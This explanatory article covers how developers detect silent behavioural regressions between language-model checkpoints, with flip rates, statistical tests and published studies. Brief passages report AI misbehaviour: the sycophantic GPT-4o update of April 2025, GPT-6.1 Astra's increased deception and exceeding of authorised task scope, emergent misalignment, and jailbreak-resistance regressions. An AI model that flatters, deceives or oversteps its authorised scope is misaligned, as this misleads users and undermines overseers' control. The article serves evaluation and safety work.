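# Detecting silent behavioural regressions between fine-tuned model checkpoints

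## What is a silent regression between checkpoints?

A behavioural regression occurs when a newer version of a machine-learning model does worse than an older one on some kind of input. The regression is silent when it raises no error and does not show in the scores that the developer uses to approve the release. Developers of language models often face this problem because they usually keep training a model after release to add knowledge, change its tone or answer complaints, and each round of training can remove something that users relied on. Software engineers have long had the same problem with ordinary programs, and researchers now adapt their techniques of regression testing, change impact analysis and fault injection to look for such losses in trained models.

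### Fine-tuning and shared weights

A language model is a neural network that computes its output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pre-training sets the weights by training the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further, using a much smaller set of chosen examples or a reward for answers that people or other models prefer. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some moment. The two checkpoints of interest are usually those from before and after a round of fine-tuning.

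A change that improves a neural network's answers to questions about tax can also alter the poems it writes, because both tasks use largely the same weights. In an ordinary program, the code for sending e-mail and the code for calculating tax are separate, so a programmer can edit one without touching the other.

Let θ be the model's weights and L the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's answers are on the training examples. One training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L, where η is a small step size and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An input x outside the training examples has its own loss ℓ, which the step changes, to a first approximation, by −η(∇ℓ · ∇L). If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the model improves on x as well. If they are at right angles, ℓ does not change. If they point in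 broadly opposite directions, the model gets worse on x, and nothing in the procedure corrects this because L contains no term for x.

Fine-tuning repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the training task. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. Freezing the original weights and training a small add-on does not remove the problem, because the add-on's output also affects answers on other subjects.

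### Which changes count as regressions

Some changes between checkpoints are improvements, and others are neutral. Suppose a bank fine-tunes its customer-service assistant to answer questions about a new savings account. The new checkpoint explains the account correctly, which is the intended change. It also opens its replies with "Thanks for getting in touch" instead of "Hello", which is a neutral change because no customer is better or worse off.

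The new checkpoint has also stopped writing account numbers in the format that the bank's other software needs. A release test for the format fails, so the engineers see this regression before any customer does. The assistant also now tells some customers with a stolen card to ring during office hours, where the old checkpoint gave them the emergency number. This change is a silent regression, since the release tests contain no question about stolen cards and the average score goes up because of the savings account.

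Whether a regression is silent therefore depends on the tests as much as on the model. If the bank had included ten questions about stolen cards and required a pass on each, the same fault would have been an ordinary failed test. Whether a change counts as a regression also depends on what the developer wanted. A model that refuses more requests may be safer or merely less useful, and it is impossible to tell which from the outputs alone.

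Developers catch some regressions in time. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI reported regressions in their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. It then adjusted the boundaries of what the models refuse, according to the extracts that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Counting what changed

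An average score can stay level while many individual answers change. For example, if the old checkpoint gets 800 of 1,000 test items right, and the new one gets 60 of those wrong but 60 others right, both score 80%.

| | New checkpoint right | New checkpoint wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old checkpoint wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

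Both checkpoints have 80% accuracy. The 60 items in the top right cell, which the old checkpoint got right and the new one gets wrong, are negative flips. The 60 in the bottom left cell are positive flips. Churn, the share of items whose outcome changes in either direction, is (60 + 60) / 1,000 = 12%. This definition of churn excludes items that both checkpoints get wrong with different answers.

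Researchers use two denominators for the negative flip rate. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai et al., 2021) divides by all the items in the test set, which here gives 60 / 1,000 = 6%. Others divide by the items that the old checkpoint got right, since only those could be lost, which gives 60 / 800 = 7.5%. The second rate equals the first divided by the old checkpoint's accuracy (6% / 0.8 = 7.5%), so the gap between them widens as the old checkpoint gets less accurate. If the old checkpoint had been right on only 500 items, the same 60 losses would be 6% of all items but 12% of the items it got right. Anyone comparing rates from two studies therefore has to check which denominator each used.

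The change in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips, divided by the number of items, so unchanged accuracy means only that the two counts are equal. If both checkpoints score 80% on 1,000 items, there could be anywhere from 0 to 200 negative flips.

The pattern in the table also occurs in practice. Xie and colleagues at Amazon fine-tuned BERT, a small language model then commonly used to classify text, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. They then fine-tuned it again, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Averaged over five seeds, the old and new models had the same accuracy, 86.03%, but the negative flip rate was 4.17% of all items, or about 4.8% of those the old model had got right. Across seven language tasks, adding a penalty for departing from the old model's predictions reduced the average negative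 flip rate for this kind of update from 4.31% to 2.99%.

However, a negative flip affects a single item, while a behavioural regression affects a kind of input. The 60 losses in the table might be spread across every topic, much as they would be if only the seed had changed. Or they might make up 60 of the test's 70 questions about drug doses, with the 60 gains all in film trivia. The table would be identical in both cases, but only the second model would be dangerous to use in a pharmacy.

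### Three techniques from software engineering

Regression testing checks whether everything that used to work still works. Programmers keep a collection of tests, each with an input and the output the program should give. They rerun the collection after every change, and a test that used to pass and now fails points to a regression. For example, a shop's billing program must charge £12.00 for a £10.00 item with 20% tax. If a programmer rewrites the rounding and the program now charges £12.01, the test fails within seconds. The method relies on knowing the right answer beforehand and on the same input normally giving the same output. It also covers only what somebody thought to write a test for.

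Engineers use change impact analysis to work out what a change could have affected. They start from the edited lines and trace which functions call the edited function, which functions call those, and which parts of the program read the data it writes. If they edit a rounding function that invoices and refunds use but the login page does not, they run the invoice and refund tests before the login tests. The analysis usually lists more parts of the program than the change actually broke. It can also miss affected parts, for example when a program decides only while running which function to call.

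Engineers use fault injection to test a system's safeguards. They introduce a fault on purpose, such as a dead server or a corrupted message, and watch whether the system copes. A variant called mutation testing measures the tests themselves. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small error, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on every copy. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the tests kill it if they can tell it from the original. If they kill 40 of 50 mutants, the mutation score is 80%, and the ten survivors show where the tests are weak. This approach checks whether anyone would notice a fault, and researchers have applied it to neural networks by altering weights or training data instead of code.

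Each technique depends on something that a trained model lacks. Xie and colleagues observe that neural networks cannot be broken down by function, and conclude that traditional methods such as unit tests, which check one small component at a time, are infeasible. They instead use a regression set, which is either the held-out examples that developers already use for evaluation or a collection of critical use cases. Change impact analysis relies on a chart of calls, but no such chart separates a model's weights for refunds from its weights for logins. Fault injection is still possible, but realistic faults are harder to design. A flipped comparison sign in a program resembles a mistake that a programmer might make, while it is much less clear what a realistic mistake in a billion weights would look like.

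### Detections and alarms

Two rates describe how well a method finds regressions. The detection rate is the share of known regressions, real or injected, that the method flags. The false alarm rate is the share of comparisons without a regression that it flags. Suppose engineers compare 100 pairs of checkpoints and know that exactly 20 contain a regression. Two methods each raise 24 alarms.

| | Alarms | Alarms on real regressions | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
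|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 24 | 16 | 16 / 20 = 80% | 8 / 80 = 10% |
| Method B | 24 | 4 | 4 / 20 = 20% | 20 / 80 = 25% |

A claim that a tool "found 24 problems" could describe either row. The count mixes true and false alarms and omits regressions that raised no alarm. Inspecting each alarm would show that 16 of method A's 24 were genuine, but not that method A had missed four regressions. To calculate the detection rate, somebody has to know how many regressions there were, and with real updates nobody usually does. The main attraction of fault injection is that the engineers know how many faults they put in.

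A lower test score can reflect both a regression in the model and errors by the oracle (whatever decides if an output is acceptable). In the system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Instant, on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that OpenAI combined with jailbreak techniques. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the oracle, an automatic grader that judges whether an answer is safe. The rest appeared to be a regression on some requests in the "illicit" category. The lower score does not show how many other regressions the test missed.

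### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented silent regression in a widely used product occurred in ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count then had 500 million users a week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and within days published the fullest account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

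OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, its engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate. They start with a pre-trained base model, train it on examples of ideal answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings come from several reward signals, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

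The April candidate combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour an agreeable answer. OpenAI's first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published no measurements that would let outsiders check either explanation or judge the size of the regression.

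The candidate then went through the normal review. It generally did well on the offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of signal to the training. A model that had learned to please its raters was therefore likely to do well on such a test, even if it had become worse in other ways. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with a different kind of failure, direct harm by malicious users.

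OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, came closer to identifying the fault than the scores did. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. The review had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. Sending a deliberately sycophantic checkpoint through the same review beforehand would probably have exposed the gap.

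OpenAI thus had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It relied on the numbers, which it now calls the wrong decision. The company watched early usage for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to including sycophancy evaluations in its release process and to letting behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

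Internal tests detected a regression in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, so the regression was not silent. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor and a tendency to exceed the authorised scope of a task, and that OpenAI shelved the release in September. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed against its predecessor.

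## What does an unchanged average score hide?

The negative flip rate comes from work on image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two ResNet-152 networks that were trained on the same photographs and differed only in their random initial weights. Each classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, yet the two differed on 10.4% of them. If half of these differences are losses, as Yan and colleagues assume, replacing one network with the other has a negative flip rate of 5.2%. Their explanation is that training can end at many different settings of the weights, with about the same average error but mistakes on different images.

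Separately trained models still share many of their mistakes. Yan and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, twice. The first version got 69.76% of the images right, and the second got 69.71% right and 30.29% wrong. If their mistakes were independent, about 21% of all images (0.6976 × 0.3029) would be negative flips, meaning images that the first version got right and the second got wrong. The measured rate was 6.44%, less than a third of that. Even so, the second version misclassified about 9% of the images that the first had got right (6.44 / 69.76), while average accuracy barely changed.

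In both of these experiments, the new network was trained from scratch. In a test closer to fine-tuning, Yan and colleagues trained a network on half of the photographs in each category, then continued training it on all of them. Its error rate fell from 28.58% to 24.92%, but 3.28% of the test images went from right to wrong. A new network trained on all the photographs from the start had a lower error rate, 23.65%, but slightly more negative flips, 3.98%. Keeping the old weights therefore prevented only a small share of the negative flips.

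Xie and colleagues found similar rates in text classifiers. When they changed only BERT's random seed, the negative flip rate ranged from 1.95% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative to 11.43% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has only about 300 items, and accuracy on it also fell by four points, so the average would have shown some of that loss. To see how much the rate depended on the choice of seeds, they trained 20 old and 20 new models to recognise paraphrases, compared all 400 pairs, and found an average rate of 4.30%. Negative flips also occurred when they switched to a larger BERT with three times as many weights. On paired questions from Quora, the switch raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the items went from right to wrong.

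### Fifty attempts per question

Those classifiers always give the same answer to the same input, but a chat model may not, so a single change from right to wrong can be due to chance. Xu and Wu (2026) dealt with this in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* by asking every model each question 50 times.

In July and August 2026, the study tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared migrations from 5.4 to 5.5, from 5.5 to Sol, and directly from 5.4 to Sol. Only the model's name changed in each request, as it would if a company moved its software to a newer model and changed nothing else. The 900 questions came from three public benchmarks: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench (following instructions, which a program can check).

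Xu and Wu call a change on an item reliable if the difference between the two models' success rates is at least 20 percentage points and is statistically significant after correcting for testing many items at once. For example, an item that the old model gets right 45 times out of 50 and the new one 30 times has fallen by 30 points and would count. A fall from 45 to 38 would not count because it is only 14 points. To check the procedure, they randomly shuffled the two models' answers 1,000 times and repeated it on each shuffle. They found no reliable changes in at least 95% of the shuffles.

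The table gives the results for all nine combinations of migration and benchmark.

| Migration | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
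| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every row, some items improved and others got worse. The average rose in six of the nine updates, by up to 7.3 points, and a company that accepted any update with a higher average would have accepted all six. In each of those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items got reliably worse, though the update with the largest rise in average was not the one with the most regressions. Where the average fell, up to 10.7% of the items improved.

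Some of the losses may also be concentrated in one subject. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average SuperGPQA score rose by 2.3 points, but the score on medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. The benchmark has only 57 medical questions, and Xu and Wu did not test whether chance could explain the fall.

The figures do not depend much on the 20-point threshold. At 25 points, the share of reliably regressed items is still between 3.0% and 12.7% in every row. But the figures are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary workload. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because an item that every model always gets right cannot be used to detect a change. They screened eleven candidates and rejected well-known ones such as MMLU-Pro, where only 2 of 30 sampled questions got mixed results. The nine rows are also not independent, since each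 of the three models appears in six of them.

Xu and Wu also simulated a company asking each question once, by drawing one answer per item and model at random. They found 175 changes from right to wrong across the nine rows. Only 87 of these were on items that had reliably regressed, and 8 were on items that had reliably improved. More than half of the 202 reliable regressions did not appear in the single answers. A list of negative flips from one run of a chat model therefore contains many false alarms and omits many real losses.

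### Strict and loose scoring

The drop in IFBench score from GPT-5.5 to Sol depends almost entirely on how strictly the benchmark treats formatting. Its official scoring program applies the same checks to each response twice, once exactly as written (the strict verdict) and once after removing certain small formatting differences (the loose verdict).

Xu and Wu found that under strict scoring, the average fell from 64.6% for GPT-5.5 to 60.7% for Sol. Under loose scoring, both models scored just under 70%, and the drop was 0.04 points. Each model gave 15,000 responses on this benchmark. Format failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while other failures barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534. Sol followed the instructions about as often as GPT-5.5 did, but more often got some detail of the format wrong.

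Whether that is a regression depends on who or what uses the output. A person reading the answer might never notice, but a program that expects a fixed format may reject it, making a badly formatted answer as useless as a wrong one. Xu and Wu apply the program's standard by using strict scores throughout their main results. They recommend reporting both strict and lenient scores. With both, a company in this case could have seen that it might solve the problem by making its own software more tolerant.

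Formatting changes can also make an update look better than it is. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average strict score on IFBench rose by 1.9 points, but the gap between strict and loose scores narrowed by 1.2 points, so the average loose score rose by only about 0.7.

### Fine-tuned, merged and new code models

Researchers at Polytechnique Montréal and Huawei built a tool that separates different kinds of fault in one domain, Python programming. Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, give the same programming tasks to an existing model and its possible replacement, then compare the code along three dimensions:

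- Logical correctness: the code has to pass its unit tests.
- Static code quality: analysis tools inspect the code without running it and report syntax errors, missing imports, duplicated passages and poor readability.
- Performance: the tool measures running time and memory use, but only on tasks that both models solved.

Abbassi and colleagues examined three kinds of model update: fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models into one) and a vendor's new release. They tested the models on 164 algorithmic problems from HumanEval+ and 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, most of which resemble everyday programming with software libraries. Each model wrote ten programs per task. Each cell in the table gives the HumanEval+ figure first and the BigCodeBench figure second, in percentage points.

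| Update | Correct programs | Syntax errors | Missing declarations or imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned | +1.95 / +3.41 | +12.93 / +0.69 | +1.89 / −3.38 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned | +14.94 / +9.32 | +1.04 / +3.44 | −1.16 / −1.65 |
| CodeLlama, merged | −18.72 / +6.71 | +9.02 / +30.77 | −3.54 / −2.55 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, merged | +25.98 / +1.95 | −1.22 / −0.26 | −0.79 / −1.54 |
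| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | +4.15 / −12.19 | +0.12 / +2.62 | +10.73 / +51.64 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | +3.48 / +11.39 | −0.55 / +0.25 | −10.55 / −28.31 |

Both fine-tuned models wrote more correct programs than their originals on both benchmarks, but both also made more syntax errors. The largest rise in syntax errors was 12.93 points, for CodeLlama, which Abbassi and colleagues summarise as "up to 12%". A program with a syntax error cannot run, so it also fails its unit tests. CodeLlama's share of correct programs still rose by two points, so its other failures must have fallen by about 15 points. Some of the programs with syntax errors may have replaced programs that were wrong in another way. Both models had been fine-tuned on Kotlin exercises, and Abbassi and colleagues suggest that this disrupted their Python syntax. They did not test this explanation, for instance by fine-tuning the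 same models on Python exercises.

The effect of merging depended on which models were combined. CodeLlama merged with Llama 2, a general-purpose model, lost 18.72 points of correctness on HumanEval+ and made many more syntax errors on both HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. DeepSeek-Coder merged with two other code models improved on almost every measure of correctness and code quality, though 9% of the BigCodeBench tasks needed significantly more memory.

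The newer GPT-4o left out declarations or imports far more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, especially on tasks that use libraries. GPT-4o-mini then did better than GPT-4o on this measure and on correctness, but its code ran significantly slower on 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks. That figure does not show how much slower the code was. Abbassi and colleagues queried all three models, which are now old, in January 2025.

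ReCatcher exposes trade-offs between kinds of fault that a single correctness score would hide. However, each number in the table is a net figure, so it doesn't show trade-offs between individual items, which Xu and Wu's evidence covers.

The choice of oracle also mattered here. Abbassi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the HumanEval+ programs written by CodeLlama and its fine-tuned version were correct. The fine-tuned model scored 3.01 points lower than the original under GPT-4o-mini's judgements, but 1.95 points higher on the unit tests. GPT-4o-mini marked as incorrect only 40% of the programs that failed their unit tests.

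### What is known about the training

Some of these results are less relevant to an engineer deciding whether to approve a fine-tuned checkpoint. Xu and Wu's study and the last two rows of the ReCatcher table concern vendor releases, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fine-tuned an existing model, started from a new base model or did something else. These results show what customers experience when they switch, but not how much damage fine-tuning alone would do.

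Rewriting a prompt can also change many answers while barely moving the average score, so changed weights are not certain to be the cause. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) changed only the prompts. On 49 questions about the legal rule against hearsay, a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini corrected 8 answers and made 9 others wrong, so 17 outcomes changed but the number of correct answers fell by only one. A vendor that edits its hidden instructions could in principle cause the same pattern.

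There is less evidence on fine-tuned checkpoints. The closest match is ReCatcher's comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning, but there are only two, and both use the same Kotlin data. Xie and colleagues compared models they had fine-tuned separately from the same BERT, and Yan and colleagues tested continued training on image classifiers. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted items that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right across several stages of training. Fine-tuning a base model brought moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic and low to moderate forgetting overall. In models that already followed instructions, a little further training changed few items in either direction, while more training had mixed effects.

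Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied the common case in which a developer replaces the base model and then repeats its own fine-tuning. They trained small add-ons for Llama 1 and Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues. Accuracy barely changed between the two, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the items went from right to wrong. Moving from Phi-1.5 to Phi-2 raised accuracy on the same test by eight points, and only 3.09% of the items went from right to wrong. Across the updates they studied, these negative flips tended to be most frequent where the average score changed least. The study covered only four pairs of base models, so this is only a tendency, but it suggests that an unchanged score is a poor reason to skip a closer check.

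### When is an exchange of errors harmless?

One could object that many of these flips do not matter, because two models with the same accuracy are equally good and the same items would have flipped the other way if the new model had come out first. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives this objection a theoretical basis. A task usually has a set of models that perform almost as well as the best one but disagree on individual cases. An update may replace one member of this set with another, so some churn is to be expected.

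The objection holds for a user who asks one question, has never used the old model and would be harmed equally by any mistake, because both models are equally likely to give that user a right answer. It also holds for a developer who cares only about the total number of errors, if every error is equally harmful and the test resembles real use.

A model can lose a skill while its average score stays the same or even rises, if the new errors are concentrated in one kind of input. Xie and colleagues built ten sets of 500 sentence pairs, each testing one feature of language. In one set, they replaced a word with a synonym, and the model had to recognise that the meaning was the same. The old BERT model made no mistakes on this set. Five larger BERT models, which differed only in their random seeds, got an average of 77% of it wrong, although the larger model was on average slightly more accurate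 on both standard paraphrase tests. Models tended to pass or fail almost all of a set, partly because the sentences in each set come from templates and are very similar. Results on real text would probably be less extreme.

Regressions also cause problems for people who use a model regularly, because they learn what they can trust it with. In an example from Yan and colleagues, new software mislabels pictures in a photo collection that the old version had right, and the owner sees a step backwards even if there are fewer mistakes overall. They add that a classifier is often one part of a larger system, and that changing it can break the parts that process its output. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, note that vendors often update hosted models silently, which forces the developers who depend on them to keep adapting.

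Echterhoff and colleagues argue that a change from one wrong answer to another can also cause problems for users. Suppose an assistant always confuses two product codes, and the staff have learned to correct the error. If an update makes it confuse two other codes instead, its accuracy stays the same but the staff's correction no longer works. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore propose a second rate, which counts every item where the new model's answer is wrong and differs from the old model's. These arguments are plausible, but neither Echterhoff and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues measured the effect on actual users.

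Many of the losses are also avoidable, so there is less reason to accept them as a side effect of improving a model. When Yan and colleagues trained the second ResNet-18 to imitate the first, with extra weight on the images that the first had got right, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

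## How can a regression be told from noise?

Suppose a new checkpoint fails 70 test items that the old one got right and passes 50 that the old one got wrong. The new checkpoint may be worse, or the difference may be due to chance, since some answers change from run to run even when the model does not. A statistical test compares the observed change with the change that chance alone would produce, but the developer first has to know which kind of chance variation could affect the results.

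### Three sources of variation

Chance enters a comparison of checkpoints in three ways:

- Sampling of outputs: a chat model chooses each word partly at random, so one checkpoint can answer the same question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow.
- Choice of test items: a test contains only some of the questions that users might ask, and another selection would give another score.
- Retraining: fine-tuning again on the same data with a different random seed produces a checkpoint with different mistakes.

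Sampling alone can produce many flips. If a checkpoint answers an item correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it is right in one run and wrong in the next is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A developer who compared this checkpoint with itself on 1,000 such items would find about 90 negative flips and 90 positive ones. Xu and Wu reduced this noise by asking every question 50 times.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next word, also removes sampling noise. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, used it to make their lists of negative flips reproducible. They also excluded answers that reached the length limit, because a grader marks a cut-off answer wrong even if the model could have answered correctly. But greedy decoding gives only one answer per item, so it can miss a drop in accuracy for users who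 receive sampled answers.

A developer deciding whether to release one particular checkpoint can ignore variation from retraining, because users will only use that checkpoint. The variation does matter to a developer who wants to know whether new training data causes a regression. Suppose a safety score falls from 84 to 80 after the developer adds the data. If five training runs without the new data give scores between 79 and 86, the fall could be due to the seed. Xie and colleagues measured this variation with their 20 old and 20 new BERT models, but repeated training costs far more for a large language model.

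### McNemar's test

The standard test for two sets of right and wrong answers to the same questions is McNemar's. It ignores the items on which the checkpoints agree. If the two are equally good overall, each remaining item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For 70 losses and 50 gains on 1,000 items, the statistic is 20² / 120 = 3.33. If the checkpoints were equally good, a statistic at least this large would occur about 7% of the time (a p-value of about 0.07). The usual 5% standard requires a statistic of 3.84, so the developer cannot rule out chance. On 4,000 items with the same proportions, 280 losses and 200 gains would give a statistic of 80² / 480 = 13.3, with a p-value below 0.001. Accuracy falls by two points in both cases, but only the larger test gives strong evidence that the fall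 is real.

Pairing the two checkpoints' answers to each item makes the statistical test more sensitive. Suppose the old checkpoint got 800 of the 1,000 items right and the new one got 780. Treating these as scores on two unrelated sets of items would give a p-value of about 0.27 instead of 0.07, because the calculation would allow for differences in difficulty between the sets, even though both checkpoints answered the same items.

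Random outputs add flips in both directions, which makes a real loss harder to detect but does not make a false alarm more likely. If sampling added another 90 losses and 90 gains to the first example, there would be 160 losses and 140 gains, and the statistic would drop from 3.33 to 1.33. Averaging several answers per item removes much of this noise, but the developer then needs a paired test for averages instead of McNemar's test.

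McNemar's test also detects only a net change. In the earlier example of 60 losses on drug doses and 60 gains in film trivia, the statistic is zero. To find that regression, the developer has to run the test on the drug questions alone, where 60 losses and no gains give a statistic of 60. The developer should choose such groups before seeing the results, because searching through enough groups will turn up one that looks bad by chance.

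### Rare failures

Small tests can easily miss rare failures. If a checkpoint fails on one prompt in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent prompts is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 prompts, so a developer needs about that many for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That chance is 63% with 1,000 prompts and less than 10% with 100. For other low failure rates, dividing three by the rate gives the approximate number of prompts needed for a 95% chance. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 prompts can conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000.

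A single failure also does not show that the new checkpoint is worse, because the old one may fail just as often. Suppose the failure rate triples from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. To have a 90% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs roughly 8,500 prompts per checkpoint, all of a kind that can trigger the failure.

### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists use the Reliable Change Index (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) to decide whether a change in a patient's questionnaire score between two visits is larger than the questionnaire's measurement error. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the index to language models by treating each test item as a patient and repeated answers as repeated measurements.

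Let p be the share of correct answers that a model gives to an item. The index is:

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S

Here S is the standard error of the difference, or how much the difference typically varies by chance. To estimate it, Cacioli splits each item's ten answers into two halves of five and calculates a reliability r from how closely the halves agree across all items. When the halves nearly match, r is close to 1. Each model's error is the spread of its item scores multiplied by √(1 − r), and S is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

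Cacioli tested two updates, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, using models with seven or eight billion weights. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. After removing questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, Cacioli classed 34% of the remaining Llama questions as reliably improved and 28% as reliably worse. For Qwen, the figures were 47% and 39%.

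These percentages are probably too high, because Cacioli uses the same estimated error, S, for every item in a pair of models. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 questions wrong every time and 524 right every time. Because these items show no variation, they lower S to 0.085 for the Llama pair, so a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But for an item that a model gets right half the time, the real standard error of the difference is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.22. Even if the update doesn't affect such an item, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more about half the time, and the difference will be counted as a reliable change. Cacioli acknowledges that using a single error is a simplification, but reports that estimating it separately by difficulty classed even more changes as reliable.

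Cacioli also compared the counts with 1,000 random reshuffles of the version labels. For Llama, the 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceeded 229, a number that 95% of the reshuffles did not exceed. But Cacioli also reports that only 21.3% of all 2,000 items changed reliably, which gives 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below 229. For Qwen, the 306 improvements narrowly exceeded the equivalent threshold of 299, but the 254 deteriorations did not. The study is therefore weak evidence about how many items really got worse, though the principle of comparing each change with its measurement error is sound. Calculating the error for each item and using more than ten answers would make the index more trustworthy.

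A regression test built from the old model's successes can overstate how much the new model got worse. Of the 187 analysed items that Llama 3 got right at least eight times in ten, 105 got reliably worse and none improved. Some of this is regression to the mean, because an item with a lucky first score tends to score lower the next time, whichever model answers. The exclusion rule exaggerates the effect by removing items that stayed at ten out of ten. A developer can correct for regression to the mean by rerunning the old checkpoint on the selected items and comparing the new checkpoint with that second run.

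Cacioli also compared single greedy answers with the index on the Llama pair. Greedy answers flagged 329 items as changed, of which the index classed 83 as unchanged. Thus 25% of the flags were false, and about 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged items were falsely flagged. Cacioli mistakenly reports the 25% as the share of unchanged items that were flagged. Greedy answers also missed 179 of the 425 items that the index classed as changed. These error figures assume that the index is right.

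### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

The tests so far require the number of items or answers to be fixed in advance. Checking the result after each batch and stopping once it looks significant raises the false alarm rate, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the overall rate is about 19%.

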